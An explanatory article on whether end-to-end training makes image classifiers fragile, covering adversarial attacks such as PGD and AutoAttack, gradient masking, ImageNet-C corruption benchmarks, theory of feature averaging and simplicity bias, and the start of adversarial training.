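# End-to-end training, modular design and the robustness of deep networks to attack and corruption

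## What are end-to-end training, modular design and robustness?

End-to-end training is the usual way to train a deep neural network. Engineers measure one error at the network's final output and use it to adjust every layer at once. Most modern image recognition relies on this method, which is convenient because nobody has to decide what the middle layers should do. The resulting networks have well-known weaknesses. An attacker can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Blur, fog and snow make many networks much less accurate. The networks' inner workings are also hard to interpret, and in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, Duan and Príncipe (2021) criticize the method for turning models into "black boxes".

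Modular design, which builds a system from parts with defined roles and interfaces, is one proposed remedy. Its supporters hope the parts will be harder to fool and easier to inspect. Testing this takes care, because people use "modular" to mean several things and "robust" to mean at least two.

### One loss, every layer

One example of a deep network is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. A layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer produces ten scores, one per class, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities.

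The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. With a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Backpropagation calculates each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new images, typically many thousands of times.

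In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to the whole system, which requires every part to be differentiable. Training corrects a weight in the first layer by passing the error at the output back through all the parts in between. The advantage is that every update serves the final goal. The drawback, according to Glasmachers, is that nothing in the training makes each part learn the role its designer intended, such as memory or planning.

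### Five things called modular

Local training changes how a network learns but can leave its final architecture unchanged. An engineer divides the classifier into blocks and gives each block its own loss, often by attaching a small temporary classifier to the block's output. No gradient from later blocks reaches earlier ones.

Intermediate supervision adds labels for features the network should represent before its final answer. For example, a bird classifier might have to output wing colour and beak shape as well as the species. The gradient from the species loss can still flow all the way back to the input layer.

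A front end processes the image before the main network receives it, such as a fixed filter or a separate generative model that cleans the image. *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (2024) describes a correction module trained end to end on image classification. Engineers can then place the module in front of networks for other tasks without retraining the module.

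In a pipeline, engineers train several networks separately and connect them afterwards. One network might find a bird in a photograph and crop the image around it, and a second might name the species. Some systems combine this with end-to-end training. *Deep Geodesic Learning for Segmentation and Anatomical Landmarking* (2018) describes a system that outlines anatomy and locates landmarks on it. The paper reports training the first two modules end to end and the third separately, because gradients could not pass through the third.

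The last arrangement combines learned parts with hand-written rules. For example, networks detect wheels, handlebars and wings, and a rule turns these detections into a label. The rule has no weights to train, and if it uses hard thresholds, it also blocks the gradient from reaching the networks.

### A modular structure can train end to end

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that separates several of these ideas. Their bird classifier has the form f(g(x)), where g maps a photograph x to 112 attributes such as wing colour, and f maps those attributes to one of 200 species with no other access to the photograph.

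They trained the same structure in four ways. In independent training, g learns from attribute labels while f learns from the true attributes. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training minimises the species loss plus a weighted attribute loss, and the gradient of the species loss passes through f into g. Standard training minimises only the species loss, without attribute labels.

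| Training | Attribute labels | Species loss adjusts g | Species error on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | no | 24.0% |
| Sequential | yes | no | 24.3% |
| Joint | yes | yes | 19.9% |
| Standard | no | yes | 17.5% |

The joint model has a modular structure and is trained end to end, so the two are compatible. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes some driving systems built the same way. Letting the species loss reach g cut the error by 4.4 points, and dropping the attribute labels cut it by another 2.4. How much modularity affects the error depends on the task, though. When Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee x-rays, the sequential and joint models had the same error, slightly lower than the standard model's. All these errors were measured on ordinary test images, so they don't show how the models would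 perform under attack.

Joint training has its own drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) warns that the learned concepts can drift from their intended meanings. The bird results don't rule this out. The joint model got 3.1% of attributes wrong, against 3.4% for the other two concept models, but these error rates measure only whether each attribute was right or wrong, and the exact scores could still contain extra information about the species.

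### Four variables that comparisons mix up

The bird experiment isolates the effect of training by keeping the structure and the photographs the same. Comparisons between "end-to-end" and "modular" systems rarely isolate a single difference. The systems can differ in how far the error signal travels, what is labeled, how they are divided into parts, and what data they train on.

The correction module from the 2024 work shows how easily this happens. Its training images include artificial corruptions such as darkening and haze. If the module is added to a classifier trained only on clean photographs, and the pair is compared with the classifier alone, both the structure and the training data differ, so either could explain a gain. The modular approach in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) also uses information that a single network does not get, because someone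 must know which corruptions are present to switch on the right modules, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For an image x with true label y, find the change δ that solves

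$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where L is the loss and ε is the size limit. The attack succeeds if the predicted label comes out wrong. Attackers maximise the loss because it changes smoothly, whereas the label flips all at once.

The subscript p determines how the size of a change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no single colour value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, sets the limits on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 limit allows a shift of about 2.3 steps in every value, or half the full range in a single value. For ImageNet,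 a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses backpropagation again, but this time the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. For the ℓ∞ limit it goes like this:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
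4. Pull back any value that has gone outside the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit. Mądry and colleagues measured it for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on attacked images. They kept the network and the limit of 8/255 fixed and varied only the attacker's effort. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven smaller PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

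The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Those attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker had the network's architecture and weights. When the researchers instead built the altered images against an ordinarily trained copy of the network and then tested them on the original, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the figure for unaltered images, so this transfer attack alone would have made the network look almost immune.

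### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might find more errors. Computing the true value is infeasible for networks of useful size. A high score can therefore mean that the network resists attack or that the attack was weak.

Gradient masking is the classic cause of a weak attack. The defence spoils the gradients that the attacker follows, but the inputs that fool the network still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.7% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, against 81.3% on clean images. The network's scores were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1, and the gradient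 rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradients and made the attack far more effective, without changing any of the network's decisions. A stronger set of attacks reduced the defence's accuracy to 40.2%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. It broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Its methods matter for modular systems because many defences that block gradients are front ends that clean the image and return something close to the original. The attacker runs the front end normally on the forward pass, then treats it as if it had changed nothing on the backward pass and sends the gradient straight through. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for the attack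 to work over many steps.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs. One is an attack that fails even with no effective size limit, since an attacker who can change every pixel freely should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such a case, in which an attack could change every pixel by the full range and a classifier still scored 16%. The signs are useful but inconclusive. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat a clean checklist as proof of robustness, although the signs miss some cases.

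The better safeguard is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly, however. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

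Some front ends withstand attack better than others. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild the image before classification. One lost most of its robust accuracy under adaptive attack, while two that produce more realistic images lost only a little.

### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and researchers who test their own defence have little reason to try very hard to break it. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a fixed minimum test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks, and the defence fails on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that still works when the network's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random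 search and no gradients.

Using several different attacks exposes weaknesses that a single attack can miss. One defence used layers that keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero, which makes the output change abruptly and the gradient unreliable. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. The smallest-change attack had no effect on it, but PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 40.0%, the random search left 20.4%, and all four attacks together left 18.5%. Across 49 models with deterministic outputs, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original publication in all but one case, and in 13 cases the figure was more than ten points lower.

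RobustBench adopted AutoAttack for its rankings, and it remains in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which averages the gradient over repeated runs. RobustBench has excluded three kinds of model because standard attacks fail on them for reasons other than robustness: models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input. Many purifiers and rule-based systems fall into one of these groups. A plain AutoAttack score for such a system is much less trustworthy than the same score for an ordinary network, and only an adaptive attack tests the system properly.

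On the other side, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This is a fair point about attackers who do not know a detector is there, but a weaker one about those who do. Tramèr and colleagues got past many detection defences by making the network's internal response to an altered image match its response to a normal one.

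### Common corruptions and ImageNet-C

Robustness to corruption is a network's average performance on inputs with damage that nobody chose with the model in mind, such as fog. Robustness to attack is its performance in the worst case, when an attacker can change the input within a limit. A network could do well on one and badly on the other.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to corruption. It applies 15 artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions,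 because the aim is to measure how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale the errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. Write E for the error rate at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

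and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

In an invented example, a network has error rates of 30, 36, 44, 50 and 60% at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet has 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96%. The sums are 220 and 400, so the network's corruption error for fog is 220/400, or 55%. The measured corruption errors of ResNet-50, a widely used network, range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7%.

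A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error to measure how much the corruption reduces accuracy. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more from its clean level than AlexNet's does, averaged over the 15 corruption types.

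### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the argument against end-to-end training is that passing the gradient of one final loss back through every layer itself makes a network fragile and opaque. If so, shortening the distance the error signal travels should help even when the labels, structure and data stay the same. Repairs that keep end-to-end training should also help only up to a limit.

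The weak form of the claim is that end-to-end training permits the failures. A loss on clean, labelled photographs depends only on how well the network labels those photographs. Many settings of the weights do this well, some robust and some fragile, and nothing in the training particularly favours the robust ones. On this view, a different loss, attacked images in the training set or better augmentation could fix the failures while keeping the end-to-end gradient. A modular design would then help only to the extent that it adds a constraint the final loss lacks.

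## How could training on one final objective make a network fragile?

To show that training causes fragility, and not just that trained networks are fragile, researchers need data on which a robust network exists and a demonstration that ordinary training produces a fragile one anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide both in *Feature Averaging*, using a small network and artificial data for which they can prove what training does. Their work is the best causal evidence so far that training on a single final objective can produce fragility, but it is much weaker evidence against passing that objective's gradient back through every layer.

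### Two labels for many clusters

The artificial data come in k clusters. The cluster centres are vectors μ<sub>j</sub> with d coordinates and length √d, all at right angles to one another. To produce an example, Li and colleagues pick a cluster at random and add normal noise with variance 1 to every coordinate of its centre. The label, positive or negative, shows only which of two groups the cluster belongs to. The task resembles sorting photographs of cats, frogs, ships and trucks into "animal" and "vehicle".

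The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of w and x, b is an adjustable constant called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Half of the neurons add to the output and half subtract from it, and the network predicts a positive label when the output is positive. Training changes only the first layer.

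Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the two labels drives all the adding neurons towards the same weights, proportional to the average of the positive centres. The subtracting neurons converge on the average of the negative centres. The trained network labels almost all new examples correctly, but perturbations of length on the order of √(d/k) flip almost all of those labels. On the same data, a network with one neuron per cluster could withstand perturbations on the order of √d.

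### A worked example with ten clusters

Take ten clusters, five positive and five negative, and let d be 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Ignore the noise. Each centre then has length √3072, or about 55.4. Write S₊ for the sum of the five positive centres and S₋ for the sum of the five negative ones. Up to scale, the averaged network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle S_+, x\rangle) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle S_-, x\rangle)$$

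At the first positive centre, μ₁, the first term is d and the second is zero, because the centres are perpendicular. An attacker has to make the two terms equal. The most efficient direction is S₋ − S₊, which lowers the first term and raises the second. After a move of t(S₋ − S₊), the terms are d(1 − 5t) and 5td, and they meet at t = 1/10. The vector S₋ − S₊ is made of ten perpendicular pieces of length √d, so its own length is √(10d). The attacker has therefore travelled

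$$\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{10d} = \sqrt{d/10} \approx 17.5$$

With k balanced clusters, the distance is √(d/k). The attacker has subtracted a tenth of each positive centre and added a tenth of each negative one, so the altered point still contains nine tenths of μ₁. Each change is small, but the network sums them.

Now take a decoupled network, which computes a separate score ⟨μ<sub>j</sub>, x⟩ for each cluster and outputs the group of the highest-scoring one. At μ₁ the first score is d and the rest are zero. To change the label, the attacker must raise one negative score, say the sixth, above the first. The best direction is μ₆ − μ₁, which has length √(2d). After a move of t(μ₆ − μ₁) the two scores are d(1 − t) and td, and they meet at t = 1/2. The distance is

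$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2d} = \sqrt{d/2} \approx 39.2$$

Spreading the change over many negative clusters no longer helps, because only the highest score counts.

No classifier can do better than this at every centre. The centres μ₁ and μ₆ are 78.4 apart and have different labels, so a decision boundary must cross the line between them, within 39.2 of at least one. Min and Vidal (2024) derived the same two distances for idealised classifiers on noisy data in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, using centres of length 1.

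With k clusters, the decoupled network is more robust by a factor of √(k/2), which is about 2.2 for ten clusters and 22 for a thousand. For two clusters the factor is exactly 1, because each label covers only one cluster and there is nothing to average. So in this model the fragility comes from labels that group many different clusters together.

### Why gradient descent averages

Training starts from tiny random weights. A positive example pulls the adding neurons that respond to it towards itself, and a negative example pushes them away. Li and colleagues show that after the first step every adding neuron responds to every positive example. From then on, all five positive clusters pull on each of these neurons. A cluster that the network fits worse than the others has a higher loss and pulls harder, so its fit catches up. The five contributions therefore stay nearly equal, and the binary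 label does not distinguish between the clusters.

This proof completed a line of work on implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Earlier mathematicians had shown where long training leads for networks of this type, with the cross-entropy loss and infinitely small steps. The direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the problem

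$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example}$$

where θ is the list of all the weights and y<sub>i</sub> is the label, +1 or −1. In words, training looks for small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this is the same as putting the boundary as far as possible from the data, which sounds like a recipe for robustness.

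The equivalence fails with two layers, as the ten-cluster example shows. A neuron with input weights w and output weight v adds at least |v|‖w‖ to the quantity being minimised. One shared neuron that gives all five positive centres a score of 1 adds √(5/d). Five separate neurons add 5/√d in total, which is √5 times as much, even before counting the biases that a robust network of this kind may need. With k clusters, sharing reduces both the minimised quantity and the network's robustness by a factor of √(k/2).

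Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this conflict occurs when training points are nearly perpendicular. Robust two-layer networks exist for such data, but every stationary point of the problem above is fragile. A single perturbation, added to negative examples and subtracted from positive ones, flips the network's classification of every training example. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on every network that this training could produce, whatever its width or starting weights. Attackers have similarly found in practice that some perturbations work on many images and some work on many networks.

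The theorem covered only the training points, and it required fewer of them than the input has dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues removed both limitations in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) by studying clustered data, where only the cluster centres have to be nearly perpendicular. In their setting, the same implicit bias makes the network both accurate and fragile on new examples, however many neurons it has.

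Li and colleagues added the form of the solution and a finite training time. Min and Vidal had conjectured that the neurons become averages, and the new proof confirms this for a slightly different set-up. The proof relies on strict assumptions. The dimension d must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, which suggests billions of coordinates for ten clusters. In simulations with k = 10 and d = 3,072, averaging still appeared, and raising the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not remove it. Small training steps and small starting weights were necessary, however. The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues need no assumption about starting weights, but they describe the limit of endless training.

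### Better labels, same gradient

Li and colleagues also gave each example its cluster's label. They trained a network with k outputs on the cross-entropy loss, then obtained the binary answer by adding the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single centre. The binary answer then withstands perturbations of size up to a constant times √d, which is the best possible apart from the constant. The proof guarantees a constant of only 1/10, which gives a radius of about 5.5 for d = 3,072, well below the idealised network's 39.2.

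The robust and fragile networks both learn end to end. Only the first layer trains in each, so the gradient travels almost no distance, and that distance cannot explain the difference in robustness. The robust network also gets intermediate supervision from the cluster labels. Local training would not add this supervision by itself. If engineers trained a deep network block by block and gave every block the same two labels, the first block would face much the same problem as the fragile network here.

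Finer labels do not guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues construct a network whose score for cluster j is ReLU(⟨μ<sub>j</sub> + S, x⟩), where S is the sum of the centres in that cluster's group. It identifies nearly every cluster correctly and has almost no training loss. In the ten-cluster example, μ₁ gets a score of 2d from its own output, d from each of the other four positive outputs and zero from the negative ones. But each score contains the shared sum, which an attacker can exploit as before. The label flips at a distance of 2√(d/(k+6)), about 27.7 here, and when there are many clusters this distance shrinks at the same rate as the averaged network's. The positive theorem therefore depends both on the labels and on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which leads to the robust solution when the network is trained on cluster labels.

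Min and Vidal got a similar improvement while keeping the two labels, so the labels alone do not determine the result. They replaced ReLU with a function that, for an input of length 1, multiplies the neuron's ReLU response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights (the power is 2 in the version they tested most). An averaged neuron has a cosine of 1/√5 with each of its five centres, so its response to each falls to a fifth of what ReLU would give, while a neuron aligned with one centre responds to that centre as strongly as before. With this change, training on two labels tends to produce separate features, and in a simulation with ten clusters the neurons learned all ten centres.

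Their proof covers only the early phase of training on simplified data, and the rest is a conjecture supported by experiments. One experiment complicates the explanation. When they trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, the new function made the networks more robust even though the neurons did not learn individual digits, so something other than clean separation must have helped.

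Later work is more encouraging about standard training. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that standard learning methods with no added defence can find a robust classifier for certain clustered data with perpendicular centres. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies the smallest case, with two neurons and one training point per label, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the boundary to the most robust place, halfway between the points. This fits the worked example, in which averaging does no harm when each label has one cluster.

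But the boundary approaches the midpoint slowly. After t steps, the distance between them shrinks only like 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This happens because the two neurons' starting weights are unbalanced. Training never removes the imbalance, which only becomes smaller relative to the weights as they grow. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to avoid this slow convergence, but they have proved it only for the tiny network. Even where implicit bias favours robustness, training for longer may be a poor way to get it.

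### From clusters to photographs

To test whether this applies to real images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on two datasets with two labels each. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the labels were odd and even. For CIFAR-10, one label covered the first five classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat and deer) and the other covered the remaining five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). They trained a second network on the original ten labels and turned its output into a binary answer by summing the scores of the first group and subtracting those of the second. Then they attacked both networks with PGD under increasingly large ℓ2 limits.

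On both collections, the network with ten labels kept more of its accuracy as the limit grew. A repeat with ℓ∞ attacks gave the same ordering. The comparison is well controlled by the standards of the field, since the photographs and the gradient's path are the same and the structure differs only at the output. The labels are therefore the natural explanation. The comparison's weak point is its use of plain PGD. The two networks produce their binary scores differently, which could make one harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust.

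To test directly for averaging, Li and colleagues took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with the small network from their theory, and trained only the new part. With two labels, each neuron's weights lined up about equally with the typical features of all five classes in its group, while with ten labels they lined up mostly with one class. This matches the prediction, but the earlier layers had already learned from ten labels, so the inputs to the small network were tidily clustered. A network trained from scratch on two labels might never form such clusters.

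The larger difficulty is that CIFAR-10 classifiers normally have ten labels and are still easy to fool. RobustBench's undefended baseline, an ordinary ten-class network, has 94.8% accuracy on clean photographs and 0% under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Going from two labels to ten may help, but it leaves nearly all of the fragility.

The perturbation sizes also do not match well. In the worked example, the averaged network flips at a distance of 17.5, almost a third of the length of a cluster centre. Attacks on photographs need far smaller perturbations. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, and RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is 1.8% of that. Averaging k clusters reduces the flipping distance to 1/√k of a centre's length, so reaching 1.8% would take about 3,072 clusters, one for every dimension of the input. This comparison is rough, because real features are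 not perpendicular and much of a photograph's brightness has nothing to do with its class. Still, merging ten classes into two cannot account for perturbations as small as those that work on photographs.

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many small, meaningful features into one fragile feature, in more complicated ways than a simple average. A label such as "dog" would then group ears, muzzles and fur together, much as the binary label groups clusters. If so, training with labels for object parts should make networks more robust, and Li and colleagues cite part-based classifiers as evidence. But nobody has counted the features that a real network merges, so the conjecture remains a plausible extension of the theorem to photographs.

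### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Another explanation starts from the data. In 2019 Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns which really do predict the class but which a tiny perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any number g(x) computed from the image. For labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

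$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, g(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if that remains true when an attacker changes each image within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can make it misleading. The averaged direction in the worked example is a non-robust feature. The number ⟨S₊ − S₋, x⟩/d equals the label at every centre, so it is as useful as a feature can be, but any attacker allowed a perturbation larger than 17.5 can reverse it. Li and colleagues present their theorem as a case where a network provably learns such a feature even though more robust ones are available.

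The main evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is an experiment with false labels. They took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, picked a new class at random, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog, altered too little for a person to notice, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

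The new network got 63.3% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so the visible content of each photograph pointed consistently to a wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real cats and dogs.

On this account, the loss rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people use that pattern to see. This is a version of the weak claim against end-to-end training. It gives no reason to expect that shortening the gradient's path would help, since a network trained block by block on the same photographs and labels would benefit from the same patterns. Changing the data did help when Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained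 network. Ordinary end-to-end training on that set produced a network with some robustness. However, they needed a robust network to build the set, so this method can't produce robustness from scratch.

The journal *Distill* published a series of replies the same year. In one, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the random-label version could let some robust features leak in, because the perturbations may carry faint traces of the new class's visible features, which a network could learn from. Goh found that this leakage could explain part of the 63.3%, but the next-class version appeared to be free of it.

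Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing perturbations that fool one network but barely affect others. A new network trained on relabelled images with these perturbations learned almost nothing about real photographs. These perturbations exploit quirks of a particular network, while others evidently exploit patterns in the data. The false-label experiment proves that non-robust features exist and that networks can use them, but it does not show how much of a network's fragility they cause.

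### Simple cues and shortcuts

Networks can also be fragile because they rely on too few of the useful features in the data. Simplicity bias is their tendency to fit the training data with simple functions. It often helps them do well on new data, but it can lead to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that doesn't hold outside the training data. For example, if nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network may learn to detect grass instead of cows.

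Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested how extreme this can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one experiment, images in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and images in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. Replacing it with a random one reduced their accuracy to chance, while swapping the photograph made almost no difference.

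This matters for attacks because a network that depends on a single cue fails as soon as an attacker changes that cue, whereas one that used both cues could be harder to fool. Li and colleagues describe feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias too, but their networks blend all the available features, while the networks of Shah and colleagues discard all but the simplest. The outcome seems to depend on whether the features are equally easy to learn. The clusters in the averaging theorem are interchangeable by design, whereas a handwritten digit is much simpler than a truck.

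The bias also has causes other than the final loss. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) summarises earlier work in which networks favoured simple functions even before training. The choice of activation function, the non-linear step in each layer, strongly affects the bias, and gradient descent can strengthen it. Replacing the training method would therefore leave part of the bias in place.

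Chang and colleagues then varied the simplicity bias in large networks. They took versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, and trained them further on CIFAR-10. In the versions built on ResNets, they replaced ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a setting β. Lowering β makes the function smoother and strengthens the bias, which they measured as the network's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image relative to fine detail. In the ResNet-50 version, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1.0 to 2.39 at β = 0.7.

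They tested the same networks on two newer sets of photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which have the same ten classes but come from slightly different sources. They also tested them under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, and on nine common corruptions. The ResNet-50 version had these accuracies:

| β | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Nine corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90.20% | 86.00% | 79.70% | 41.21% |
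| 0.9 | 90.90% | 86.00% | 79.45% | 40.68% |
| 0.8 | 91.35% | 87.65% | 81.25% | 28.07% |
| 0.7 | 92.30% | 87.15% | 78.63% | 26.59% |

A stronger bias helped on the newer photographs but hurt under PGD. A moderate increase worked best for corruptions. The ResNet-101 version showed a broadly similar pattern. Chang and colleagues used another method to adjust the bias in a version built on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Weakening the bias there raised accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 32.5%. There was no consistent trend under one attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients.

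These results support Shah and colleagues on attacks but conflict with their findings on distribution shift, where test data differ from the training data. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Shah and colleagues built data in which the simple cue failed at test time, and the newer CIFAR photographs contain no cue designed to fail. A preference for coarse patterns works well when those patterns still indicate the correct class at test time.

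The attack figures should be read more cautiously than the others. On the unmodified ResNet-50 version, an attack that takes many small gradient steps left 88.3% accuracy, while a single large step within the same limit left 53.9%. A well-tuned multi-step attack should be stronger, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a warning sign, so the true robust accuracies are probably far lower. Smoother functions also give attackers more useful gradients. Chang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on their smoothest networks were slightly more effective against other networks too, so some of the fall in accuracy under PGD may come from these gradients rather than from greater fragility.

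## Can better objectives and adversarial training repair an end-to-end network?

If a network's loss covers only clean photographs, the most direct repair is to add attacked ones. Adversarial training does this without changing the layers, the labels or the path of the gradient, so its success counts against the strong claim about end-to-end training. On CIFAR-10, it has raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 75%.

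### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, in which the engineer picks the weights θ that make the attacker's worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside is the problem that PGD tackles, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. Each round goes like this:

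1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Run PGD on each one against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, with their original labels.
4. Backpropagate that loss through every layer and adjust the weights.
5. Throw the altered photographs away and start again with the next batch.

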